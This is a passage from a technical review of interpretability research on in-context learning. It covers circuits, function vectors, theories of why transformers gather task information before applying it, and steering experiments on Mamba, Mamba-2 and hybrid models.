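In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which the model applies a rule instead of choosing a label. They turned off links between positions in Gemma-2 2B by replacing the keys and values on each link with ones from a prompt of random words. This let them test which links are enough to do the task, a stricter test than finding which links hurt performance when cut.

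Their simplest circuit has links from each demonstration's input to its output, from all the outputs to the final token, and from the query to the final token. Each demonstration has to represent the task on its own. They then added links between demonstrations where a task needed them. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was as follows:

| Task | Full model | Simplest circuit | Circuit chosen for the task |
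|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For the capital-city and capitalisation tasks, information clearly has to pass between the demonstrations. The links between them mostly carry the type of input or output, such as "city", and sometimes the rule itself. These links matter less for capital cities in larger models, where the simplest circuit, which omits them, scored 0.78 with 9 billion parameters and 0.80 with 27 billion. On capitalisation, however, the largest model scored only 0.34 without them.

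Most of this exchange between demonstrations happens in the lower half of the network. The middle and upper layers then collect the results at the final token, largely through the outputs of the demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues identified the top function-vector heads for each task and found that most of them lie on these links to the final token, so the circuit helps explain what goes into a function vector.

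Bakalova and colleagues made the exchange between demonstrations more important by using verbs such as "put", whose past tense is the same as the present, so a pair like "put → put" could also be an example of copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations were such pairs, the full model still scored 95%, but the simplest circuit scored only 56%, compared with 93% on normal prompts. Adding a wider set of links between demonstrations raised the circuit's score to about 90%.

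When a prompt mixes clear and ambiguous example pairs, the clear pairs normally carry a stronger or more specific signal than they would without the ambiguous ones. Bakalova and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.46 when they replaced what the final token read from the clear pairs with activations from a prompt containing only clear pairs. Replacing what it read from the ambiguous pairs made little difference.

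In the person-to-sport task, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when people were paired with the wrong sports, so the final token needs only the information that the inputs are people and the outputs are sports. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition. In the other four tasks, wrong pairs on the same links made the model fail.

### When the query chooses what to read

The main disagreement is whether the query determines which demonstrations the final token reads. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing either the keys or attention's query vectors, on the links from the outputs to the final token, with ones from another prompt for the same task. If the model needed to find demonstrations similar to its query, accuracy should have fallen. On the capitals task, it went from 0.80 to 0.81 with either replacement, and it hardly changed on the other four tasks. They conclude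 that attention does not favour demonstrations that resemble the query.

Their result shows that the answer does not depend on heads attending more to demonstrations that resemble the query, but heads may still do so. Every demonstration in a country-to-capital prompt illustrates the same rule, so a head could attend mostly to "France → Paris" when the query is Spain and to "Japan → Tokyo" when it is Korea, and collect the same information about capitals each time. Comparing attention weights across queries would reveal this preference, but measuring accuracy would not.

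The two kinds of task also need different information from the prompt. A new country's capital is not among the demonstrations, so the model can't copy the answer and needs the rule, which should become clearer with every example it reads. In the restaurant prompt, the answer is already there, but half of the labels are wrong for any query, so a head that copied all the labels equally would leave "bar" and "foo" tied. Made-up labels therefore favour retrieval, while rules the model already knows, such as capitals or past tenses, favour a summary that works for any query.

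Real sentiment labels fall in between. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* compared prompts that use meaningful labels correctly with prompts that swap them, so that "good" marks the bad reviews, for instance. The margin for the answer that follows the demonstrations was 5.40 nats with the correct labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. (A margin of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1.) If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

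R + P = 5.40 and R − P = 0.35

so R is about 2.9 and P about 2.5. Nearly half of the model's preference for the right label comes from what the words mean, and most of that half does not run through the retrieval heads. An ordinary sentiment benchmark mixes the two contributions, which may be one reason why cutting the links from labels to the final token cost Llama 3 8B only part of the benefit of its demonstrations.

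The same model may well use both mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from scratch can develop either an induction-like circuit or one that pools the context into a task vector. For large models, the evidence for a summary comes from Gemma-2 and the best evidence for retrieval from Qwen3-4B, so some of the disagreement could come from the models rather than the tasks. Running both tests on one model would separate these explanations.

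In either case, the label tokens gather information without using the query. If the model summarises the task, the final token can hold much the same task information for every query, and the later layers apply it. If the model retrieves labels, the information that the final token collects from the demonstrations already depends on the query. A task vector taken from the restaurant prompt would then not work well. If the dummy query were a compliment, the copied state would mostly contain "foo", and inserting it into a prompt that ends with a complaint would push the model towards the wrong answer.

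## Why would a trained network gather first and apply later?

The architecture lets a transformer use the query in its earliest layers, so if trained models gather task information first, something about the tasks or the training must favour that order. Most theories of why come from small networks trained on artificial problems, where researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and compare it with what each layer achieves.

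### Measuring in stages

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, explain the gathering phase as a series of measurements. Their model has to infer a hidden rule θ from K demonstrations, but each layer can pass only a few numbers between tokens. Layer l computes an average over the demonstrations:

φₗ = (1/K) × [λₗ(z₁, Φₗ₋₁) + … + λₗ(z_K, Φₗ₋₁)]

Here z₁ to z_K are the demonstrations, λₗ is what the layer measures in each one, and Φₗ₋₁ is the list of results from earlier layers. The layer then adds its own result, φₗ, to the list. Attention averages the measurements, and the feedforward blocks use the results so far to determine what the next layer measures. After the last layer, the complete list serves as a function vector, and a final feedforward network applies it to the query.

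A one-layer network is like someone playing twenty questions who has to write all twenty in advance. A player who hears each answer before asking the next question can narrow down the possibilities much faster. To compare deep and shallow networks fairly, Raj and Reddy fix the total number of measurements, M. A deep network makes one measurement in each of M layers, and a shallow network makes all M at once. Depth then helps only if the result of one measurement changes which one should come next.

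Under a Gaussian prior, it never does. In Raj and Reddy's test problem, each output is y = θ·x plus noise, and θ differs from prompt to prompt. A measurement returns one component of θ plus noise with variance τ². If that component follows a normal distribution with variance V, the variance left after the measurement is

Vτ² / (V + τ²)

With V = 1 and τ = 0.1, the remaining variance is about 0.0099, whether the measurement is 0.2 or 2. The result changes the estimate but not how much uncertainty remains or in which directions. The best plan is therefore to measure the M directions in which θ varies most, and training can build that plan into a single layer.

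### The tree example

Depth does help when the possible rules branch like a tree. Raj and Reddy use a tree of height 8, in which each of the 256 leaves is a possible rule and the path to it from the root makes eight left-or-right turns. Each of the tree's 255 branching points has its own coordinate in θ, which is zero if the path misses that point. Otherwise, the coordinate's sign gives the direction of the turn and its size is κα^(m/2), where m is the point's depth, counting the root as 0. Setting α = 0.5 and κ to about 0.71 gives θ a length of 1.

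An adaptive network uses the full signal for each measurement. It first measures the root's coordinate, whose sign shows which branching point comes next. The next layer measures the coordinate at that point, and so on down the tree.

Fixed measurements can't depend on which of the 2^m branching points at depth m is on the path. A network could measure every branching point separately, but this takes seven measurements for the first three levels and 255 for the whole tree. It needs fewer if a single measurement adds up all the coordinates at one depth. For this measurement to have length 1, each coordinate must have a weight of 2^(−m/2), which weakens the signal by the same factor, to κ(α/2)^(m/2).

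| Depth | Branching points | Signal, fixed measurement | Signal, adaptive measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The noise has a standard deviation of τ = 0.1. The signal drops to this level at depth

fixed: 2 log(τ/κ) / log(α/2) ≈ 2.8

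adaptive: 2 log(τ/κ) / log α ≈ 5.6

The adaptive network therefore resolves about twice as many levels. Knowing the first three turns exactly leaves about 12% of the squared length of θ unknown, while knowing the first six leaves about 1.2%.

The limit of 2.8 applies only to fixed plans that use the less demanding kind of measurement. A network with enough measurements could instead cover the upper levels point by point. Raj and Reddy also searched numerically for the best fixed plan, combining both kinds of measurement. They included separate points only from the top four levels, so a slightly better plan may exist.

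They then trained three kinds of model: one with M layers that each made one measurement, one with a single layer that made M measurements, and one with a single layer and no feedforward blocks. Under the Gaussian prior, all three had about the same error. Under the tree prior, the deep model did better than the best fixed plan from the search. The single layer with feedforward blocks closely matched that plan, so its disadvantage probably did not come from poor training. The deep model still did worse than the simple turn-by-turn strategy, and neither longer prompts nor more elaborate feedforward blocks made a meaningful difference.

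To test whether the deep model adapted its measurements, Raj and Reddy used activation patching on an eight-layer model. A layer's keys determine what it measures, so they recorded the keys from a prompt for one leaf and inserted them, from a chosen layer onward, into a run on a prompt for another leaf. If the measurements were fixed, replacing the keys would have little or no effect on the error. The error rose sharply when the paths to the two leaves split near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It barely changed when the leaves were close together or the replacement began late.

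This is good evidence that early results control later measurements, but it doesn't explain why the model would use the query last. In the main model, information from the query cannot reach the demonstrations, and the query has no effect until the final feedforward network. Causal order also keeps query information from reaching the demonstrations in language models, but it doesn't prevent the query from having an effect earlier. The regression problem doesn't require the delay either. The answer θ·x is a sum with one term for each level of the tree, so a network could add each term as soon as it had resolved that level.

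Raj and Reddy also tried standard linear and softmax attention, where the query's token can attend to the demonstrations at every layer. Depth still helped under the tree prior, but they did not test at which layer these models began to use the query. The theory therefore explains why gathering might take many layers, if real tasks have this kind of branching structure, but it assumes that gathering comes first.

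### Recognising a stored task or counting what follows

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a standard two-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in a sequence, then traced the circuits that formed. The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains over ten possible symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A table of 100 probabilities, called a transition matrix, defines each chain.

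One circuit, which they call a task recognition head, identifies the chain and then uses what the weights store about it:

1. The first layer combines each symbol with the one before it and encodes the pair.
2. Attention in the second layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to form a task vector.
3. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

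The encoding in the first step has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB contain the same number of As and Bs, and the average of a linear code would reflect little more than those counts. The first feedforward block provides the nonlinearity, so the average can contain information about which symbols follow which.

The other main circuit is a statistical induction head. Its first layer copies each symbol into the next position. Its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages the symbols that followed them. If the current symbol is A, and B followed three of the four earlier As, the circuit predicts B with about 75% probability. This works for chains that the model has never seen.

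Which circuit forms depends mainly on how many different chains are in the training data.

| Number of chains | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model learns to recognise the stored chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head forms first, and a task recognition head later takes over |
| More than about 7,000 | The induction head remains |

The lower threshold comes from a race between the circuits. More chains take longer to memorise, while the induction head forms at about the same speed regardless of the number of chains. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. At 94 chains, some of 64 training runs formed an induction head and others never did, although the runs differed only in their random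 starting weights.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how many transition matrices the model can store and retrieve. The estimate of 7,000 comes from extrapolating the time models took to switch circuits, and a second method gives about 5,000. Both thresholds are specific to this small model, whose hidden states have 64 dimensions. Pooling can also work for tasks the model has not stored. A simplified model that could not form an induction head learned to predict new chains from a task vector, as long as the vector had at least about 100 dimensions and the training data contained enough chains.

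Gibson and colleagues confirmed the role of the task vector by moving it from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another. The model then predicted the next symbol from the first chain's transition matrix. Moving the output of an induction head should not have the same effect, because that output contains only the matrix row for the current symbol, which would be the wrong row in a sequence that ends in another symbol.

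The task recognition head gives a simple reason for the order of the phases. The last step uses the average, which is computed from the encoded pairs, so the model cannot apply the task before it has gathered the evidence. But a two-layer network has only one place for each of these steps. In a deeper network, the task vector could form early or late, or keep improving while later layers already use it.

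### Improving the answer at every layer

The gradient-descent account has no separate gathering phase. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes this account to von Oswald and colleagues, who argued that each transformer layer performs one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. Gradient descent normally trains a network's weights, but here it would adjust a temporary estimate of the rule as the prompt passes through the layers.

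Suppose the demonstrations are 1→2 and 2→4, the rule is y = wx, and the query is 3. A step of gradient descent changes the estimate of w to

w − η × average of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η is the step size. With η = 0.2 and a first estimate of w = 1, the error halves at each step. Newton's method, which Fu and colleagues propose instead, makes faster progress by also estimating the inverse of S, the sum of the squared inputs. It repeatedly replaces its estimate M with 2M − M²S and multiplies the result by the sum of xᵢyᵢ to get w. The prediction for the query, whose correct answer is 6, then develops as follows.

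| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 6.00 |

With either method, the network learns the rule and answers the query at the same time, so it could output an answer after any step, and the next step would improve it.

Ahn et al. (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, gave theoretical support for part of this account. For a single layer of linear attention trained on random regression problems, they proved that the best possible weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to suit the data. For several layers, they proved that the weights at certain critical points of the training objective, where its gradient is zero, carry out one such step per layer. This result doesn't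 guarantee that training reaches those points.

Fu and colleagues compared a trained transformer's predictions at each layer with those of gradient descent and Newton's method on linear regression. The middle layers each made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, and some made as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. The transformer also performed well on data on which gradient descent converges slowly. The predictions of LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, did not improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues note that later researchers found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method, so the two explanations may be closer than they seemed.

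Which method is right matters little for the two-phase account, because both improve the answer gradually. Gradual improvement can still produce curves that seem to show phases. The error in Fu and colleagues' transformer fell fastest from layer 3 to layer 8, then more slowly because little error remained. An accuracy score that gives credit only for answers very close to correct would stay low and then jump, even if every layer did the same kind of work.

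Fu and colleagues also had to train a new output layer for each depth to read these predictions. Early exit is done without this training, so low early-exit accuracy in the first half of a language model is weak evidence against gradual improvement.

The evidence that real language models work this way is weaker. Earlier research had reported that in-context learning changes a model's internal activations much as fine-tuning on the same examples does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that one of the similarity scores was misleading, because two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 on it. With a corrected score for attention outputs, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 0.086 over five datasets, and an untrained one averaged 0.088. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model scored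 higher (0.22 against 0.15), so there is some similarity, but it is weak.

Deutch and colleagues also describe a structural objection, which they call layer causality. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on gradients from all later layers, but in a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. When they updated each layer without information from later ones, the average score for attention outputs over six datasets rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. They stress that this objection does not apply to most of the regression studies, where the temporary estimate is a small function and not the whole model. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) likewise concludes that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

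The question is not settled even for regression. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. This counts against their having learned a general method for least squares, but it is weaker evidence against their having learned gradient descent tuned to the training data. In the example above, if the inputs were 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, a step size of 0.2 would make each update overshoot by exactly the size of the error, so the estimate would never improve.

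### Learning from transformed inputs

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, find a boundary between layers, but put it in a different place. In their problems, each label is

y = w·F(x) + noise

where F is a fixed neural network and w changes from prompt to prompt. A transformer can learn F once in training and store it in its weights, but it has to work out w from each prompt. The natural division of labour is for the lower layers to compute F(x) for every input, including the query, and for the upper layers to learn w from the transformed examples.

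Guo and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this with gradient descent in its upper layers, so their account can include the previous one. They then trained 12-layer transformers and used linear probes to look for the same steps. F's output became readable at the input tokens later when F was deeper, at layers 1, 3, 4 and 5 for an F with one, two, three and four layers. It became readable at the label tokens around layers 5 and 6, which suggests that the model copied it there. In the clearest case, the model computed F(x) by layer 5, copied it to the label tokens at layer 6, and began to learn w at layer 7.

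In a stronger test, Guo and colleagues replaced the first four layers of a trained model with a newly trained one-layer transformer and gave the combined model plain linear regression problems that did not involve F. Its predictions were nearly optimal, although the one-layer transformer alone did no better than a trivial guess. The upper layers had evidently learned a general way to fit w.

The boundary reflects the structure of the data. Every problem uses the same F, so the best method is to compute F first. Language may have a similar structure. Recognising that a restaurant review is a complaint is useful whatever the labels are, so a model can do it before it has learned whether complaints are labelled "bar" or "foo". But in that case the lower layers process the query as well as the demonstrations, and the upper layers both learn the task and apply it.

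### The patterns that each account predicts

The accounts differ on when task information should appear, when the answer should become readable, and how long the model needs access to the demonstrations.

| Account | Task information | Answer | Access to demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive inference | Broad differences between tasks appear first, then finer ones | Appears at the end | Needed until the last measurement |
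| Task recognition head | Appears once the model has averaged the evidence | Appears after that | Needed until the averaging is done |
| Statistical induction head | The final token gets only the part that its query needs | Appears with the task information | Needed when the final token looks for matches |
| Gradient descent or Newton's method | Improves at every layer | Improves at every layer | Needed until little error is left |
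| Transformed inputs | Appears only in the upper layers | Improves in the upper layers | Needed mainly in the upper layers |

Sia and colleagues' masking results for translation fit the first two rows best, because Llama 3.1 still needed the query well after it stopped needing the demonstrations. If the estimate had nearly converged by then, gradual improvement could explain why the demonstrations became unnecessary, but not why the query stayed necessary for so long. The account based on transformed inputs predicts that blocking the demonstrations in the upper half of the layers would do serious damage, but it did not.

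However, the model already knows how to translate, while the regression studies are about learning new rules. With made-up labels, the circuit in Qwen3-4B looks more like the one Guo and colleagues describe, because the model classifies the sentences before it matches the query with the labels.

The U-shaped TDNV curve distinguishes less clearly between the accounts. With a fixed query, gradient descent should bring all the prompts for one task towards the same prediction. TDNV should then keep falling, and the late rise would need another cause. If the lower layers only transform inputs, TDNV for similar pairs of tasks, such as next-letter and previous-letter, should stay high until the upper layers. Under adaptive inference, such tasks should separate gradually during the gathering phase, and later than pairs that differ more obviously.

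## Do state-space models show the same two phases?

Mamba also shows the U-shaped TDNV curve, in which the spread within tasks falls and then rises relative to the distance between tasks. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the phenomenon "holds even in the absence of attention" and that the mechanism is not specific to transformers.

The curve supports the first of these claims better than the second. In transformers, the U shape came with a peak in task-vector accuracy near the minimum and a rise in early-exit accuracy after it. Jiang and colleagues report those two accuracy curves only for transformers. Their saliency maps need attention weights, which Mamba doesn't have, and they used a transformer, Amber, to check that an untrained model gives a flat curve. The Mamba result therefore shows that the final token's hidden states first group by task and then spread out. It does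 not show whether later layers use the groups or at which layer the answer appears.

Different computations could also produce similar curves, because the confounds in the letter tasks, such as differences in vocabulary and wrong answers, can affect TDNV in either architecture.

The measurement also leaves out Mamba's recurrent states. The demonstrations can influence the final token only through these states and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. A recurrent state could separate the tasks well before the final token's hidden state does.

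### Tasks in the recurrent state

In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts with 32 demonstrations of tasks such as naming a country's capital or changing present tense to past, and saved the resulting recurrent states. They then took the state from a shorter prompt and looked for the most similar saved one, comparing states at layer 32 of 64. Two demonstrations in the shorter prompt were enough to reliably find a state from the right task, and for some tasks one was enough.

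The researchers chose layer 32 because intermediate layers encoded the task most reliably, which fits a gathering phase. But vocabulary may explain part of the result, since only the English-to-French prompts contain French words. States also formed groups for tasks that Mamba could not learn, so grouping does not show the model can use the information.

In a second experiment, Pióro and colleagues tested whether a model could use saved states to do a task. They averaged several states, started the model from the average, and gave it a query. Averaging eight states, each built from four demonstrations, worked about as well as, or slightly better than, reading all the demonstrations in one sequence. This is close to a task-vector experiment, because the model does the task without demonstrations in front of the query. However, it replaces the recurrent states of every layer at once, so it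 cannot show at which layer gathering ends. Replacing one layer's state at a time would be more informative.

Fading memory may be why the separate short prompts did slightly better. Suppose a layer multiplies its recurrent state by a factor a between one demonstration and the next, and demonstration i adds zᵢ. After K demonstrations the state is

S = z_K + a z_K₋₁ + a² z_K₋₂ + … + aᴷ⁻¹ z₁

Let the demonstrations be independent with variance V, and let the mean contributions of two tasks be a distance D apart. The TDNV value of the pair, computed on this state, is then

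(V/D²) × (1 − a)(1 + aᴷ) / [(1 + a)(1 − aᴷ)]

For the one-layer attention model, the value was V/(KD²), which keeps falling as K grows. Here it levels off at (1 − a)/(1 + a) times V/D². A demonstration such as "a→A," has four tokens, so a is about 0.66 if the decay factor per token is 0.9, and about 0.96 if it is 0.99.

| K | One-layer attention | Recurrent layer, 0.99 per token | Recurrent layer, 0.9 per token |
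|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.302 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.208 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.208 |

With the faster decay, 32 demonstrations in one sequence give 0.208 V/D², while averaging eight states from four demonstrations each gives 0.302/8, or 0.038 V/D². Real layers set their decay token by token and can retain relevant information, so the gap should be smaller in practice. Measuring how TDNV changes with K in Mamba would still be worthwhile, because a curve that levels off early would suggest a different way of gathering the same information.

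### How answers develop through Mamba's layers

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence on Mamba's layers in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*. They trained a 24-layer Mamba and a 12-layer transformer, each with about 9.5 million parameters, to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They then measured how good the prediction would be if the model stopped after each layer.

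Their probe applies the model's own decoder g, which turns a hidden state into a number, and corrects the result:

prediction after layer l = scale × g(hₗ) + shift

For each problem and layer, the probe's scale and shift were fitted on ten queries, and its error was measured on 40 others. With only two fitted numbers, the probe cannot learn the regression problem itself, whereas a probe trained on the whole hidden state might. But like early exit, the two-number probe can miss answers that the decoder cannot read.

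On two kinds of linear regression, the logarithm of the error fell almost in a straight line through the layers of both models, so each layer removed a similar fraction of the remaining error. Grazzi and colleagues concluded that Mamba, like the transformer, improves its solution step by step. When a small neural network generated the data, the improvement began only after some initial layers. For decision trees, the error stayed high through more than half of the layers in both models.

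The linear problems do not fit the two-phase account well, because the answer improves from the start, not only after the model has identified the task. Decision trees fit better, but the probe decodes only predictions, not the task. The flat first half could be a gathering phase, or the model could already hold partial answers that the decoder cannot extract.

Grazzi and colleagues also found a U-shaped error curve that is unrelated to the two phases. They trained Mamba on prompts with 40 examples and tested it on linear regression prompts with 160. The error was lowest in the intermediate layers and rose in the later ones.

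The shape of such curves depends heavily on the task. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang (2026) trained four-layer models to track a quantity along a sequence and used linear probes to read it from each layer. When the quantity was whether a string of bits had contained an even or odd number of ones, it became readable gradually in the transformer but only at the last layer in Mamba. When it was the nesting depth of brackets, it was readable from the first layer in the transformer and became so gradually in Mamba. These models learned their tasks in training, not from demonstrations. Still, if the task can change which architecture shows the gradual rise, it can also make the two look alike, so the similar TDNV curves may be partly due to the simplicity of the letter tasks.

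### Steering six models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, intervened on six models of similar size: two transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids. They used 17 datasets that draw on stored knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 that require understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech. With and without 16 correct demonstrations, the models had these average scores (macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, out of 100):

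| Model | Token mixing | Knowledge, none | Knowledge, 16 | Text, none | Text, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attention | 24.8 | 68.0 | 33.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Attention | 36.1 | 69.6 | 27.7 | 38.1 |
| Mamba-1.4B | Mamba | 13.9 | 62.4 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Mamba-2-1.3B | Mamba-2 | 20.5 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Hymba-1.5B | Attention and Mamba side by side | 23.1 | 60.4 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
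| Zamba2-1.2B | Attention between Mamba-2 layers | 25.0 | 62.6 | 34.5 | 35.0 |

On the knowledge tasks, all six models gain at least 33 points from demonstrations, so any internal differences between them are not due to some models failing to learn in context. On the text tasks, Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gain almost nothing, but they can learn new labels. When Wang and colleagues consistently replaced the text tasks' labels with wrong ones, 16 demonstrations raised Mamba-2's score on the new labels from 35.8 to 40.3.

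They identified the heads that carry task information by ranking heads with the patching method that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors. In the steering test, they took the top 2% to 20% of heads and added each head's average output on correct prompts to its output on prompts without demonstrations. In the ablation test, they kept the demonstrations and replaced the heads' outputs with averages over all datasets of the same kind, which removes task-specific information. They used randomly chosen heads from outside the top 20% as controls.

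On the knowledge tasks, steering clearly raised performance in the transformers and in Mamba. Wang and colleagues also steered one whole layer at a time, and steering Mamba's middle layers had a large effect. This layer result is the best evidence that Mamba has something like the two phases, because it shows that the middle layers can supply task information that the remaining layers then apply to a new query. The result also matches where *State Soup* found the clearest task groups.

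Mamba-2 was the exception. Steering its top heads made little difference, but ablating them hurt performance about as much as it did in the other models.

### Why steering might fail in Mamba-2

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba-2 doesn't depend on function-vector heads to retrieve task information and uses its heads for other purposes. They hypothesize that each of its many heads is too small to capture a task. In the abstract, they also speculate that Mamba-2 learns in context by a different mechanism.

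However, the comparison with Mamba is uneven. Mamba has no separate heads, so Wang and colleagues counted each of its 48 layers as one head. Mamba-2 has 64 heads in each of its 48 layers, or 3,072 in total. Steering 20% of the heads therefore means steering nine complete layers in Mamba, but 614 small heads spread across the network in Mamba-2.

If Mamba-2 spreads task information thinly over its heads, the method could miss it. Suppose the total effect of the task information is 1 in both models. In Mamba, four layers contribute 0.2 each and the other 44 share the rest, so the top nine layers carry just over 0.8. In Mamba-2, all 3,072 heads contribute equally, so the top 20% carry only 0.2, however they are ranked. Steering would then have little effect, but ablation could still hurt performance, because it would remove a fifth of the task information along with anything else those heads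 contribute.

The ranking also used only 25 sampled prompts and one random seed. In Mamba-2, the top 2% of heads for knowledge tasks and for text tasks overlapped by 9.8%, about five times what chance would give. The top 20% overlapped by 20.9%, almost exactly what chance would give. The two kinds of task may use different heads, but the figures would be the same if the ranking were mostly noise below the first few dozen heads.

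Steering a whole layer is a fairer test because it adds the average outputs of all 64 heads together. Wang and colleagues report that no layer in Mamba-2 has an effect like that of Mamba's middle layers. Neither small heads nor information spread over the heads of one layer should matter when the whole layer is steered, so this result is a problem for both their explanation and the alternative. Information spread over many layers could still explain it.

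Another possibility is that averaging removes the information. A Mamba-2 head's output is essentially Sᵀc, where S is the recurrent state and the vector c depends on the current token's hidden state. If S is the same for every prompt of a task, the average output is Sᵀ times the average of c. If c points in very different directions for different queries, its average is small, and the steering vector contains little of the information in S. Inserting the recurrent state itself, as Pióro and colleagues did in Mamba, would avoid this problem.

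*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides independent evidence that Mamba-2's recurrent states contain information that is hard to find in its hidden states. Wang and Reid estimated how a small change in an activation changes the model's final hidden states on average, and used this to translate activations into words. They looked for concepts that a prompt requires but does not name, such as Seattle in a question about the location of the Space Needle. In Mamba-2, the recurrent states revealed these concepts better than the hidden states did on all six kinds of prompt. For intermediate results in arithmetic, the recurrent states scored 0.795 and the hidden states 0.460, where 1 is perfect. The experiments did not involve in-context learning from demonstrations, and editing the concepts redirected the model's answers only to a limited and variable degree.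 Still, the results suggest that a test based only on head outputs is incomplete.

Steering can fail in transformers too. Li and colleagues added function vectors to Gemma 3 models but could not get them to do tasks without demonstrations. *Attention Mean Fields* reports that injecting a vector for the capitals task into GPT-2 small made the model name a capital on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the vector transferred no task information.

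Wang and colleagues' scoring would miss such a partial effect. For knowledge tasks, they compare the model's scores for the possible answers in the dataset and pick the highest. In the capitals task, every option is a capital, so a vector that only steers Mamba-2 toward naming a capital would not improve its result. Looking at the model's unrestricted answers would show whether steering has no effect.

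Training is a further difference between the models. Wang and colleagues had no control over the training data, and they point out that even Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 differ somewhat inside despite their similar attention layers. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, show how much the starting point of training can matter in a state-space model. In their simplified model, the answer to a query is a label that appears earlier in the prompt. Each of P inputs usually has the same label, so the model can also do fairly well by memorising. If ε is the share of labels that are flipped and α is the fraction of the relevant example that survives until the query, training initially favours reading the prompt when α is above roughly

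√((1 − 2ε)/P)

With 100 inputs and 10% flipped labels, this threshold is about 0.09. A decay factor of 0.9 per token compounds to this value after 23 tokens, and one of 0.99 after 240. Below the threshold, the model memorises first and may take an extremely long time to start using the prompt, even though its memory is large enough. Two state-space models whose layers can compute the same things could therefore differ in how much they rely on their prompts because of how training began.

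### Hybrids and text-understanding tasks

In both hybrids, the benefit of steering on knowledge tasks came mainly from the attention heads. This is more striking in Zamba2, where the middle attention layers had the largest effect even though fewer than a tenth of the heads are attention heads. In Hymba, each layer has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head, so most of the top heads would probably be attention heads even if the ranking were random.

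Hymba's Mamba heads do contribute, since steering them together with the attention heads worked better than steering the attention heads alone. Wang and colleagues removed one head at a time and tested the model on prompts with correct demonstrations. Removing the Mamba head in the first layer consistently caused the largest drop on knowledge tasks. That head's only input is embeddings, so it may supply information about the query or the format rather than the task.

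Zamba2's recurrent heads are Mamba-2 heads, so their weak effect may have the same cause as the null result in Mamba-2. The tests also cover only what heads write at the final token. Recurrent layers could gather task information at the labels, or prepare the final token to retrieve it, with attention performing the last step. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues for a similar division in retrieval, in which recurrent layers build attention's query vectors. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025), by contrast, finds that retrieval in two other hybrid families depends only on the attention layers.

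Steering worked much less well on the text tasks in every architecture. It lowered Qwen2.5's performance, and steering the recurrent heads lowered the performance of both hybrids. Wang and colleagues conclude that function vectors are not central to these tasks. For Mamba-2 and Zamba2, the demonstrations raise the text score by half a point or less, so a function vector has almost no improvement to reproduce. This does not explain the result for Qwen2.5, whose score rises 15 points with demonstrations. However, most of these tasks are classification, where averaging a head's output can cancel the information that separates the labels, as with the restaurant reviews. Steering with an averaged vector could therefore fail on such tasks even if the model uses the two phases.

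### Newer recurrent models

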